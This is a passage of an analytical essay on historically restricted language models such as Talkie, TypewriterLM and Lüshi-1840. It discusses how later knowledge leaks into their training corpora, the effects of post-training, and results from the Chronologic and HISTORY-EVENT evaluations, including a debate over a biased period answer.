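Agreement between the raters was 0.554, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters found the task hard and often had to look up what people knew in 1914. Attitudes were even harder to judge, because the raters couldn't look up the answer to a question like "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

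The ratings also had no baseline, because nobody had rated the real passages. The fine-tuned model's score of 0.800 would match genuine writing from 1914 if the experts accepted only 80% of that writing, but would fall 20 percentage points short if they accepted all of it.

The intruder test provided the baseline by including authentic prose among the options. It was also easier for readers, who only had to choose the answer that seemed most authentic and did not need a fixed idea of what was acceptable in 1914. The experts picked the real passage 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from blind guessing. If the fine-tuned model had been a perfect imitation, it and the real passages should have split their 128 votes about equally, but the real passages received 83 and the model 45. That difference was statistically significant, as was the fine-tuned model's lead over GPT-4o.

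Readers may have identified the models by an anachronism or by a chatbot's manner, which would give a model away whatever year it was imitating, and the test does not show which. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) provides some evidence on manner alone. In that study, professionally trained writers and AI models, including GPT-4o, imitated the styles of 50 award-winning authors, and other trained writers compared the excerpts blind. When the models worked from instructions and examples, the odds of a reader choosing the AI excerpt as closer to the author's style were 0.16 times the odds of choosing the human one. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on individual authors' complete works, the ratio rose to 8.16. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

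So fine-tuning can remove much of a chatbot's manner without new pretraining. This is compatible with the intruder test because the human competitors in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues were also imitators, and it is easier to beat a good imitator than to pass for the original.

### "It is not yet known"

The plausibility scores are probably too high for the modern models. Raters did not penalize answers for including disclaimers about what was not yet known in 1914, or for saying that the speaker was unfamiliar with something "as of 1914". Such statements appeared in up to 20% of generations, depending on the model.

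A doctor in 1914 could well have written that the cause of beri-beri was uncertain, but not that it was *not yet known* to be a dietary deficiency, unless he already suspected the answer and expected others to confirm it. To write that, a model has to draw on the later discovery and on the fact that it came later, which is knowledge the prompt tells it not to use. These answers show the hindsight that Göttlich and colleagues warn about.

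In the earlier example, Alice knows about recent events and Bob stopped learning in 2020. A model playing Bob would have nothing to disclaim, and an Alice who lied about her knowledge would not mention it. The disclaimers read more like an Alice who keeps reminding everyone that she is only pretending. The assistant character, which post-training has taught to be accurate and open about its limits, may persist underneath the role. Alternatively, the model may be imitating modern educational writing about 1914, which is full of remarks about what people did not yet know. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

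Filtering out the disclaimers would not make the answers authentic. GPT-4o's paragraph about cold light contains none and is unmistakably modern anyway.

### Whether period pretraining is necessary

Underwood and colleagues tentatively concluded that reliable simulation of historical perspectives may require pretraining on period prose. Their experiments show that cheaper methods fall short, but this is only part of the case, because they never put GPT-1914 through either human test. They included it only in the dating test, where the fine-tuned model did slightly better. GPT-1914's prose was so muddled that it might have lost the intruder test as well, for reasons unrelated to anachronism. The researchers call pretraining the only one of the three methods guaranteed to be free of anachronism, but that guarantee is based on the dates of the books, and no reader checked the model's answers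 to confirm it.

The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested fine-tuning and prompting exhaustively either. They fine-tuned only the smaller modern model and used fairly simple prompts. The case against prompting has since weakened. In *Chronologic*, their 2026 benchmark, Underwood and colleagues found that OpenAI's newest models usually come within a few years of a target date, while GPT-4o missed by about 79 years.

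The case against fine-tuning has better support. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2025), Fittschen, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuning and pretraining on the same historical text. They divided books from 1750–1940 into five periods and took 10 million tokens from each. They trained a small model from scratch on each sample and fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a modern model, on the same sample through an adapter. They tested whether the models could complete sentences with word senses that the *Oxford English Dictionary* first records after the model's period.

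In one test sentence, the police tow a car to a "pound", a sense the dictionary dates to 1970. The Llama model fine-tuned on text from 1750–1820 ranked "pound" first, while the model trained only on that text did not rank it in its top hundred. This doesn't quite prove leakage, because pounds for stray animals are much older than cars, and a model without later knowledge might guess the word. Fittschen and colleagues therefore divided each model's success on future senses by its success on senses already in use, and the fine-tuned models still leaked more. They were also more fluent, scoring above 80% on a grammar test, compared with 70% to 74% for the small models trained only on period text.

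So a modern model can take on a period voice through fine-tuning and still keep its knowledge of later periods. Voice still matters because it can convey ideas. Underwood and colleagues cite an 1888 medical textbook that names the "real cause" of blood flow, where a modern model writes of its "primary driver". The old phrase implies a single cause, which the new one avoids doing.

A consistent voice is only part of character, though, and these experiments did not test whether a model's values stayed the same across situations. No one argued with the 1914 writer or kept the conversation going for twenty turns, and GPT-1914 never had to answer a question. Its low divergence shows that it continued period books in something like a period style, but is very little evidence of how firmly it would hold any opinion.

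Better pretraining would not correct for the fact that some texts were more likely to survive than others, so *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (2026) separates claims about texts from claims about whole populations. A much larger GPT-1914 might represent the books of its period very well and still misrepresent most of the people who lived then.

Such a model would also need post-training before anyone could interview it. Underwood and colleagues point out that no authentic conversations exist between a person of 1914 and a twenty-first-century questioner, so developers would have no genuine examples to train the model on.

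## Talkie and TypewriterLM: how later knowledge enters restricted models

Talkie and TypewriterLM, two models from 2026, are fluent enough to interview. Their developers post-trained them partly on material drawn from period texts. But both have given answers containing facts from after their cutoffs, which weakens the contrast between them and a prompted persona.

### Two models and a twin

Levine and colleagues trained Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because American works up to that date are in the public domain. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, for about 2.6 passes over a corpus of 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98% of that corpus comes from books in Harvard's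 library, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and trials at London's Old Bailey.

Talkie's matched twin, trained on a large collection of web pages called FineWeb, did better than Talkie on standard tests, especially tests of knowledge. The gap roughly halved when Levine and colleagues removed questions that would have made no sense in 1930. The two models were close on basic language understanding and arithmetic.

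Bad transcription probably explains part of the remaining gap. All of Talkie's text comes from paper, and old scanning software makes many errors when transcribing it. In controlled experiments, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions of old texts reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%. So Talkie and its twin differ in the cleanliness and subject matter of their text as well as its date, and any of these could cause a difference in their behaviour. A twin trained on modern books and newspapers that had gone through the same scanners would be a closer match.

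### Later text under an earlier date

Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction". That is accurate enough for some purposes, such as testing programming. Nobody wrote Python programs before 1931, so when Talkie is given a few examples of Python and writes a correct decoding function by changing a plus to a minus in the encoding function, it can't be repeating one from its training data. The description is not accurate enough for questions about history, as their own post shows.

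When asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what laws he had signed, Talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, in office "from 1933 to 1937", and listed three New Deal laws. The names are roughly right, but the answer dates both the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, when Congress passed both in 1933. A model trained on only a few stray documents about the New Deal might well get the names roughly right and the dates wrong. A caption credits the answer to the 13-billion-parameter model, but the accompanying text attributes it to an earlier version with 7 billion. The larger model also contains some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

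The developers had screened the corpus with a classifier that looked for anachronistic sequences of words. They write that such a screen can miss modern documents with wrong dates in their catalogue records, and old books to which a later editor added an introduction or footnotes. The second kind is harder to catch because the title page and most of the words are old.

TypewriterLM's developers found that later knowledge can also enter through misleading dates. Their filter used the primary date in Harvard's records, which for a journal can be the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could enter the corpus under an eighteenth-century date. An early version of the model, asked about the Civil Rights Act, replied that "The Civil Rights Act of 1964 abolished segregation in the USA". The question had already mentioned the abolition of segregation, so the evidence of later knowledge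 is the year. Luo and colleagues traced it to a probable source in the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that started in 1789. The second version of the model does not reproduce the answer exactly.

They traced another leak, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, to a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. The volume dates the founding to 18 October, but the model gave 27 November. They have not found the source of a third answer, which correctly dated the International Labour Organization to 1919.

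In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) had to date pre-modern Chinese books without the year of publication that English library books come with. He first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines, which assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of 502–557. The resulting corpus contained very little from the Qing dynasty, which began in 1644, but had twentieth-century material scattered through it. Liu then re-dated the books, cleaned them paragraph by paragraph, and searched the result for signs of later text that his cleaning rules had not used. He still found at least four books that were probably too late to include, and a medical classic containing 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

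Translations cause a similar problem. The Polish project *Wieszcz-XIX*, whose cutoff is 1918, took some of its text from a library that classifies works by literary epoch, not by date of translation, so 79 translations still in copyright remained in the corpus. The project's developer estimates that later text from the library makes up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. The project also found 13 scans of modern editions in the Internet Archive, none of which could be identified from the archive's date field.

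Stricter filters would also discard genuine period text. The Polish sources include a 1908 loan with repayments running to 1968 and an encyclopedia entry in which scanning software misread 1289 as 1989. Levine and colleagues found that newer transcription systems, which use models trained on both images and text, read old pages more accurately but tend to insert modern facts, so the team is developing its own.

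### Modern models as teachers

Talkie's developers began post-training with instructions and responses they made from the etiquette manuals and from cookbooks, encyclopedias and collections of fables. They then had Talkie answer a range of synthetic requests and trained it towards the answers preferred by a judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The judge's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, the developers trained Talkie on selected conversations between itself and Claude Opus 4.6.

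In the judging stage, Claude could influence Talkie without telling it any later facts. Talkie wrote the answers, but Claude's judgments determined which ones training made more likely, and Claude judged them as a 2026 assistant would. If Talkie is treated as a mixture of authors, this gives more weight to the old authors who sound most like a good chatbot. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from a modern model "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically", and report that the 7-billion-parameter version spoke in listicles after this training. They hope eventually to use vintage models as the judges.

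*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) recommends Talkie for behavioural research because its temporal limits come from training rather than role-play. This is largely true of Talkie's knowledge but less true of its conversational style, which a modern model helped shape.

Luo and colleagues tried to keep modern language out of post-training with a rule they call lexical grounding. For a source passage *p* from before 1913, let V(*p*) be the set of words it contains, and let A be a short list of function words such as "the", "this" and "thou". A response *y* to be used in training must satisfy

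every word of *y* ∈ V(*p*) ∪ A,

and any numeral must also appear in the passage. A program discards every response that fails, after allowing for scanning errors and small changes such as word endings. Suppose the passage reads "The comet's tail points away from the sun." The response "The tail points away from the sun" passes, while "The tail is made of gas" fails because "made" and "gas" are not in the passage.

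The developers built a set of about 1,000 examples this way. A language model ranked the candidate responses, Claude Opus wrote a question to fit each chosen response, and human reviewers checked the questions for modern knowledge. The developers then trained the 1913 model to write questions for given answers and used it to produce a second set of 287,860 pairs, which a language model again filtered. They trained a separate chat version of TypewriterLM on each set, which I will call the small-set and self-instruct versions.

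The rule restricts vocabulary but not opinion. If a sermon contains the sentence "Woman is not the equal of man", the response "Woman is the equal of man" passes, because it only drops a word. Keeping responses close to their sources makes such reversals less likely, but a modern judge could still favour the more agreeable sermons.

The rule did not make the model much less useful. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the small-set version won 46.5% of comparisons with GPT-1900, another vintage model, which its developer post-trained on answers a modern model wrote freely. However, GPT-1900 has less than half as many parameters, so the rule may reduce usefulness more than this comparison suggests.

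### How surprising the future is

One way to check a cutoff is to measure how improbable a model finds descriptions of real events. Luo and colleagues put each event in a short text, ending with the year it took place, and computed

BPB = NLL / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

BPB stands for bits per byte. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is minus the sum of the natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens. Dividing NLL by ln 2 converts it to bits, and dividing by the number of bytes in the text allows comparison between models that tokenize text differently.

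Take "Civil Rights Act abolishes segregation in the USA. This took place in 1964.", which is 75 bytes long, and suppose for illustration that a model gives it an NLL of 83.4. Then

BPB = 83.4 / (0.693 × 75) ≈ 1.60.

That is the average for the base version of TypewriterLM on events after 1913. Its average for earlier events is about 1.24, which would give a text of this length an NLL of 64.2. An NLL that is 19.2 higher makes the text about 200 million times less probable.

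The events come from HISTORY-EVENT, a collection of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 that the researchers took from Wikipedia's timelines. The vintage models' scores begin to rise around their cutoffs, while those of Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, stay fairly flat. Talkie's developers saw a similar rise on nearly 5,000 events from the *New York Times*, which was steepest for the 1950s and 1960s and then levelled off.

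These averages show that most later knowledge is missing, but they are poor at detecting small leaks. Liu ran a related test on Lüshi-1840, his 983-million-parameter model trained on the re-dated Chinese books. He divided its surprise at historical annals by a modern model's, and the ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. In smaller models, adding later court records and books amounting to 2.7% of the training text reduced this figure from 1.33 to 1.16, so the test is sensitive to that amount of later text. But none of his tests on the finished model revealed the late books and editorial notes he had found by searching the corpus.

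### Leakage divided by recall

HISTORY-EVENT also includes a more direct test, in which a model is asked whether it knows of an event and, if so, what it was and when it happened. Luo and colleagues removed descriptions that contained a year, then kept the 1,744 events about which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, could answer correctly. Gemini also graded the answers by two standards. The relaxed standard required some correct, specific information that was not in the question, and the strict standard also required the right year.

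For events before the cutoff, a correct answer counts as recall. For events after it, a correct answer counts as leakage. These are the relaxed scores, with leakage divided by recall in the last column:

| Model | Recall of earlier events | Leakage of later events | Leakage ÷ recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 8.8% | 0.3% | 3.4% |
| Talkie, chat | 53.3% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| TypewriterLM, self-instruct | 20.3% | 0.6% | 3.0% |
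| TypewriterLM, small set | 20.5% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The chat version of Talkie leaks more later knowledge than the self-instruct version of TypewriterLM. However, a later fact can leak only if it is both in the training data and recallable by the model. TimeCapsuleLLM, a small model trained on London texts from 1800–1875, leaked nothing, but it also recalled only 0.5% of earlier events, so the result is little evidence that its data excluded later ones. If a model recalls leaked events about as readily as earlier ones, dividing leakage by recall gives a rough estimate of the share of later events that got into its data. By this measure, Talkie does better, at 1.7% compared with 3.0% for the self-instruct version of TypewriterLM.

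I would not put much weight on this reversal, because the percentages represent only about nine leaked events for Talkie and seven for TypewriterLM. If chance alone governs which events leak, the 95% interval for TypewriterLM's adjusted rate runs from roughly 0.65 to 4.9 times Talkie's, so the two rates could easily be equal. The small-set version of TypewriterLM also has a slightly lower adjusted rate than Talkie. Under the strict standard, Talkie leaked nothing and the self-instruct version leaked one event.

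Dividing by recall probably also understates how much later knowledge got in. An important event of 1850 may appear in thousands of volumes, while a leaked event of 1950 may appear in only one, so a model is less likely to recall the later event. But a model can occasionally guess a correct detail about an event absent from its training data, and the relaxed standard counts that as a leak.

Comparing Talkie's two rows helps show whether post-training brought in later facts. Leakage rose from about three events in the base model to nine in the chat version, but recall rose sixfold. Claude may have passed on some facts, but the simpler explanation is that the base model already contained them and post-training taught it to answer questions.

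This evidence all concerns dated facts, and nobody has measured a comparable leakage rate for social values. A first step would be to have the base and chat versions of one model complete the same period letters to a newspaper, on questions such as divorce or the vote, and see whether post-training had shifted the opinions. This test would miss later values that entered through the pretraining data, but it would detect some of those the modern judges added.

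### Inventing an answer

A restricted model that lacks some knowledge still responds when asked about it. When asked about the world of 2026, Talkie described steamships, railroads and penny novels, The Decoder reported. That was at least a response to a request to imagine the future. Lüshi-1840's invention is less obvious. Given the opening of a definition of the "fire-wheel carriage", a mid-nineteenth-century Chinese word for the train, it added "so named because it has the force of fire". The model trained on Liu's faulty first corpus had described it as what people now call a train. The invented explanation is the better sign that a model lacks later knowledge, but a reader who didn't know the word could take it for a fact.

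In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model would express ignorance. They trained a model with 318 million parameters on Classical Chinese texts, without a date restriction. They then gave it 92 real historical events, 92 invented ones and 92 real ones with an invented detail, such as the poet Su Shi presenting the emperor with the art of flying. Average perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the text less well, was 31.3 for the real events, 74.7 for the invented events and 132.8 for the real events with an invented detail.

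Its answers hardly reflected this. Phrases such as "I do not know" appeared in 8.3% of answers to familiar questions but only 3.5% of answers to unfamiliar ones. Classical authors often use such phrases out of politeness, as when a minister calls himself too foolish to know and then gives detailed advice, and the model had apparently learned to use them the same way. When asked what Bitcoin was, it described the ritual jades of the Zhou dynasty. Chen and colleagues also found no significant increase in expressed doubt for unfamiliar questions in seven English and Japanese models.

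They conclude that a model needs explicit training to answer "I don't know". Their evidence fits this conclusion, but they counted set phrases, used models of at most 1.6 billion parameters, and did not train a version with human feedback to see whether it would learn this. Lüshi-1840 can't settle the question either, because it exists only as a base model. HISTORY-EVENT uses post-trained models, but an invented battle and an honest "I have not heard of it" both score zero.

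Prompted personas tend to fail in the opposite way, by revealing later knowledge. GPT-4o and related models, for example, sometimes remarked that something was not yet known in 1914. A restricted model may lack that knowledge and still give a confident answer. Historians have reason to prefer a model that lacks later knowledge, but they should not expect its answers to indicate what is missing.

Details that a model invents can also look like leakage. A reader of the history newsletter Res Obscura asked Talkie about the poet Wallace Stevens, and Talkie's answer was that he came from Chelsea, Massachusetts, and had published "several volumes of verse". Stevens came from Pennsylvania and had published one volume by 1930, so the reader took the answer as an anachronism. It might be one, but a model with no information about Stevens except that he was a poet could also have made up the several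 volumes, just as it got the birthplace wrong.

### Whose character it is

Benjamin Breen, the historian who found that Talkie's median guess at the year was about 1860, calls the model "a free-floating, mid-Atlantic ghost of 19th century print culture". In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* he also describes asking 70 instances for their profession, age and home. Nearly all the answers described men, surprisingly many of them from London, with occupations such as physician, journalist and gentleman. The answers described different people who could plausibly have written the corpus, rather than one consistent person. A cutoff also does not teach a model to distinguish between the decades before it. In *Chronologic*, Underwood and colleagues found Talkie only modestly good at writing in the style of a requested decade.

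Breen suggests that post-training the same base model on court records would change its voice and even its standard for a good answer. The change in voice alone would raise a problem. If the etiquette manuals supplied Talkie's manner, that manner is evidence about those manuals and Claude's preferences more than about 1930.

Another of Breen's projects, *Who does Talkie say it is?*, examines how easily Talkie's account of itself changes. He asked the model "Who are you?" while turning single neurons, the small computing units of the network, up or down. The answers included an Egyptian sin-cleanser, a water-hen and Rebellion personified. The simulator account predicts that a model pushed out of one character will adopt another recognizable one, and these are at least characters. But an AI system chose some of the showcased replies for being surprising and readable, so duller or incoherent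 replies may be under-represented. Telling whether Talkie's identity is unusually easy to change would also require the same experiment on a post-trained version of the web-trained twin.

Poibeau argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that such models represent the structure of surviving archives, not past minds. Literacy, genre and preservation have shaped those archives. He proposes a "validity ladder" of claims about texts, discourse and populations. If 70 of 100 of Talkie's answers were against votes for women, that could support a claim about the texts it was trained on, provided post-training had not changed the proportion. A claim about public debate would need some account of which texts people read and argued over. A claim about what most people thought would need evidence from outside the archive.

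In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object to how the builders chose that archive and presented the result. They argue that a corpus of English-language print, assembled from ready-made collections, is likely to over-represent white, male and elite writers. When asked whether it would let a black professor teach its child, Talkie answered that it would not, because "the association would be injurious to him". Polay and colleagues say that a casual user has no reason to read such an answer as the view of a particular group. Farr discussed data sourcing with two of the builders five months before the release, and says they showed only vague interest in her questions about gaps in the corpus.

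The concern about the corpus is sound, and Breen's 70 self-descriptions support it. The answer about the professor is weaker evidence about the archive because it is a single sample. Black scholars and newspapers had been publishing for decades by 1930, and a hundred answers to the same question would show how often their views appear. Polay and colleagues also say the team missed its chance to work with historians, though Breen and another historian, Mackenzie Cooley, consulted on the project.

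The builders had addressed some of these points before the critique appeared. In their launch post, Levine and colleagues warned that Talkie could produce offensive answers, and explained that they had used only English because they needed to know the sources well enough to check them. They called adding other languages a high priority, partly to include more diverse perspectives. On the podcast Hard Fork, David Duvenaud said that the team wanted everything to be publicly available and that 1930 was the latest date with almost no legal trouble. But the team has not released the training data, which makes it harder for others to check how narrow the corpus is.

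The sharpest disagreement is about guardrails. The team described training the model not to give such answers as putting "their thumb on the scale". Polay and colleagues reply that the choice of data had already biased the model. Both are right, but the two influences affect research differently. A narrow archive gives a partial picture of the period's values, while guardrails would add modern values to the model. Since releasing the model, the team has added a filter that hides flagged answers behind a "Show it anyway" button. The critics would prefer a warning that the answer is incomplete and reflects, at best, a narrow view of the past, because this would inform the user without changing the model.

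## Chronologic: Talkie and frontier models write as people of 1831–1930

In September 2026 Underwood and colleagues released Chronologic, a set of 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. They gave the questions to Talkie, which has little knowledge of anything later, and to modern models, which have to answer without using that knowledge. Talkie did better than the modern models when the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to authentic answers, but much worse when the models wrote their own answers.

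### Questions with a speaker attached

There was no single "Victorian view", so Underwood and colleagues framed every question with a date and often a particular kind of speaker.

One question reads, "How central was Thomas Babington Macaulay to the emergence of Western education in India?" Macaulay was the British official who argued in an 1835 minute for teaching Indians in English. The frame names a 1922 history of Indian education by Baman Das Basu, a physician, nationalist and historian, and the model must choose the answer Basu would have given. In the authentic passage, Basu credits Indians themselves and notes that they had the Hindu College long before Macaulay's minute. One of the wrong options comes from a British government commission of 1882, which held that Macaulay's advocacy "turned the scale against the Orientalists". That option is real nineteenth-century prose and would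 be a good answer from a colonial official, so sounding old is not enough to get this question right.

About two-fifths of the questions are cloze tasks, in which the model supplies a missing sentence or phrase. Just under a third are generation tasks, which call for a short passage or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. The remaining 234 test knowledge and inference, and a model should decline to answer 62 of them. For example, a model writing as the author of a 1924 radio handbook is asked to name the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, a device that did not exist until the 1940s. The right answer is "insufficient information", which the instructions tell models to use when nobody in the given setting could have known.

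The authentic answers come from 187 texts. The researchers drew books at random from Harvard's scanned collection and rejected famous authors, whom commercial models might have memorized. They then added more books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English books published in cities including Bombay, Peking and Tokyo. To check for memorization, they blanked out obscure names in 60 passages and asked four models to fill them in. The models failed all 240 times. The researchers did not run this check on the two models that later scored highest on generation, but there is no particular reason to think they would have done much better.

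### The probability of an authentic answer

When a model's weights are public, a researcher can compute the probability it gives to any text. For an answer *y* with *n* tokens, following a question and frame *x*, the score is

ℓ(*y*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ log P(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁).

Dividing by *n* keeps long answers from losing merely because they are long. Each question comes with three to seven distractors, which are wrong in substance or in style, and the option with the highest score counts as the model's choice. These are the percentages of questions on which that choice was authentic:

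| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 |
| Talkie's matched twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on old books | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 |

The cleanest comparison is with Talkie's twin, which was trained on the modern web. Talkie chose the authentic cloze answer more than twice as often as the twin. Each question has one authentic answer among four to eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% to 25% of the time, and the twin did about as well as chance. The two Qwen models without fine-tuning, both from Alibaba, did worse. The options are long enough for style to determine which one a model chooses, and a model trained on modern text assigns higher probability to modern wording.

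Most of Talkie's lead on cloze questions seems to come from having seen enough old text rather than from never having seen new text. Underwood and colleagues trained the Qwen model further on only 119 volumes from 1875–1924, about 14.6 million tokens, and its cloze accuracy rose from 8.6% to 36.2% even though it kept all its modern training. Talkie kept a clear lead in the other two columns, but it is also nearly twice the size of that Qwen model.

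None of these models is yet good enough for the research that likelihood scoring is meant to support. A historian might take advice from a conduct book of 1910, vary the date, nationality or genre in the frame, and see how the probability of each piece of advice changes. That requires reliable probabilities. The researchers measured them with the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower is better. Talkie scored 0.157 and the twin 0.163. If the average is taken over the options, a model that gave each of five options a probability of 20% would score 0.160.

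### Judging answers by comparison

Likelihood scoring is hard to apply to closed commercial models and to reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The researchers let these models write freely and had a Claude model judge the results. On 520 of the easier questions, the judge compared each answer with the authentic one, without knowing which was which, and the answer passed if it was at least as good. In trials with known answers, the judge accepted 2.7% of wrong answers and rejected 4.2% of valid ones.

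The other 346 questions, including all the generation tasks, have too many shades of grey for a pass mark. Their 2025 study had shown that readers are better at choosing between two passages than at rating one alone, so here the judge compared passages in pairs. The Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a scale. It gives every passage *i* a strength θᵢ, so that

P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)).

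The strengths work much like chess ratings. One question, taken from an American army engineer's 1861 notes on coastal defence, is whether rifled guns would make the new 15-inch smooth-bore guns obsolete. Two authentic passages from the notes have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40. Claude Opus 5's imitation has a strength of 1.34, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash's has −1.61, and passages from other books of 1873 and 1864 have −2.33 and −3.12. By the formula, the weaker authentic passage should beat Gemini's imitation 95% of the time but Claude's only 51%.

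GPT-4o's answer said that both kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". The judge compared it with each of the six passages twice, swapping the order. It beat the two old books both times and lost to the two imitations both times. If it also lost every comparison with the authentic passages, it won four of twelve. Its fitted strength is −1.65, which corresponds to 4.1 expected wins, and the fitting essentially works by matching expected wins to actual wins. The question's rubric already described Gemini's imitation as "too confident that rifled guns will eventually triumph". GPT-4o's answer probably lost for the same reason, as it assumes that the technology will mature, which an engineer in 1861 did not know.

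To get a score between 0 and 1, the researchers take Δ, the answer's strength minus the average strength of the authentic passages, and compute

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* + *b*Δ)).

Chronologic sets *a* so that an answer equal to the average authentic passage scores 0.9. GPT-4o's Δ is about −4.5 and its score was 0.159, which implies that *b* is roughly 0.86. An answer as strong as the weaker authentic passage would then score about 0.72, or 72 out of 100, so a score in that range doesn't necessarily mean the answer is an obvious fake.

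The scale's values have more decimal places than their precision justifies. When every authentic passage beats every distractor, the size of the gap between them depends largely on an assumption in the fitting method. The method also treats the judge's two verdicts on a pair as independent evidence, though a judge with consistent preferences will tend to give the same verdict twice. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) reviews models that allow for dependence between comparisons, and describes them as more realistic but numerically difficult to use.

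Six people also chose between pairs of answers to 90 of the questions. Any two of them agreed 66.7% of the time, and they agreed with the automated ranking 68.9% of the time. The ranking therefore matches a reader's choices about as often as another reader does, though readers often disagree on this task.

### Frontier models ahead in free generation

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
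|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 32.6 |
| Talkie, chat | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
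| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 23.7 |

All columns run from 0 to 100, and higher is better. On generation, the part closest to speaking as a person of the period, GPT-6 Astra leads Talkie's chat version by 38.5 points. Underwood and colleagues estimate from readers' choices that the chance of a reader preferring the higher-scoring model's answer starts at 50% and rises by 5 percentage points for every 10 points between the two models' scores. By that estimate, a reader would choose GPT-6 Astra's answer over Talkie's about 69% of the time. This figure is an extrapolation, because the researchers deliberately gave readers many pairs of nearly equal quality and had less data on large gaps.

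Talkie scored 6.9 points higher than GPT-4o on generation, but this gap is also below the 11 points the researchers require for statistical significance.

Modern models did well even where they had to conceal knowledge. The knowledge column covers 234 questions, including 62 that a model should decline to answer. GPT-6 Astra lost the equivalent of only about nine questions, so even if all its errors were among those 62, it must have declined correctly on at least 53. This suggests that a prompted model with a clear instruction can usually behave as if it had not heard of the ferrite rod antenna. The study gives no separate figure for Talkie on the 62 questions, and Talkie's overall knowledge score was so low that it could have failed all of them.

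The chat version of Talkie scored oddly low on the cloze questions, at 6.3, when it had to write the answer. The base model picked the authentic answer 39.5% of the time when it only had to assign probabilities. The tests are too different for a direct comparison, but the drop suggests that Talkie often failed to do what the question required, regardless of what it knew about the period. Writing a clause to fit the middle of a paragraph is an unusual task, and training on etiquette manuals does little to prepare a model for it.

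### The right decade in a machine's voice

For date fidelity, the researchers trained a model to estimate when a passage was written. Its typical error on genuine text was 16.7 years, so they did not take its estimates at face value. They ranked each answer among authentic passages of similar length and date, according to how much too late or too early the estimator placed it. If a model's answers were indistinguishable from period prose, their percentile ranks would spread evenly from 0 to 1. With W as the average distance from that even spread, and W₀ as the distance that authentic passages show by chance,

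date fidelity = 100 × (1 − max(0, W − W₀) / (0.5 − W₀)).

A model whose answers all looked more modern than any authentic passage would have W = 0.5 and score 0. A model whose answers all ranked exactly in the middle would have W = 0.25 and score only about 50, because real writers vary and the model's answers would not.

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.3 and Talkie's chat version 87.7. On average, Talkie's answers looked 12.6 years too late. Its training data probably contains more books from the end of the century than from the beginning.

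The human authenticity score comes from another trained model, which separates real period prose from machine imitations. GPT-6 Astra gets the decade right but still sounds like a language model, scoring 23.7. Talkie did only slightly better, at 32.1. Post-training with Claude cannot be the main reason for Talkie's low score, because the base version scored 32.6 without it. The detector may have learned Talkie's particular habits, because the researchers included Talkie's output among the imitations used to train it.

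They advise against giving this score much weight, since fine-tuning raises it so easily. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on 340 examples from old books raised it from 11.9 to 88.4. The model's generation score rose by 9.8 points, just short of statistical significance, and its cloze score fell by 26.7. A model can therefore learn a convincing period voice from a few hundred examples while getting worse at deciding what to say in it.

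### Caricature

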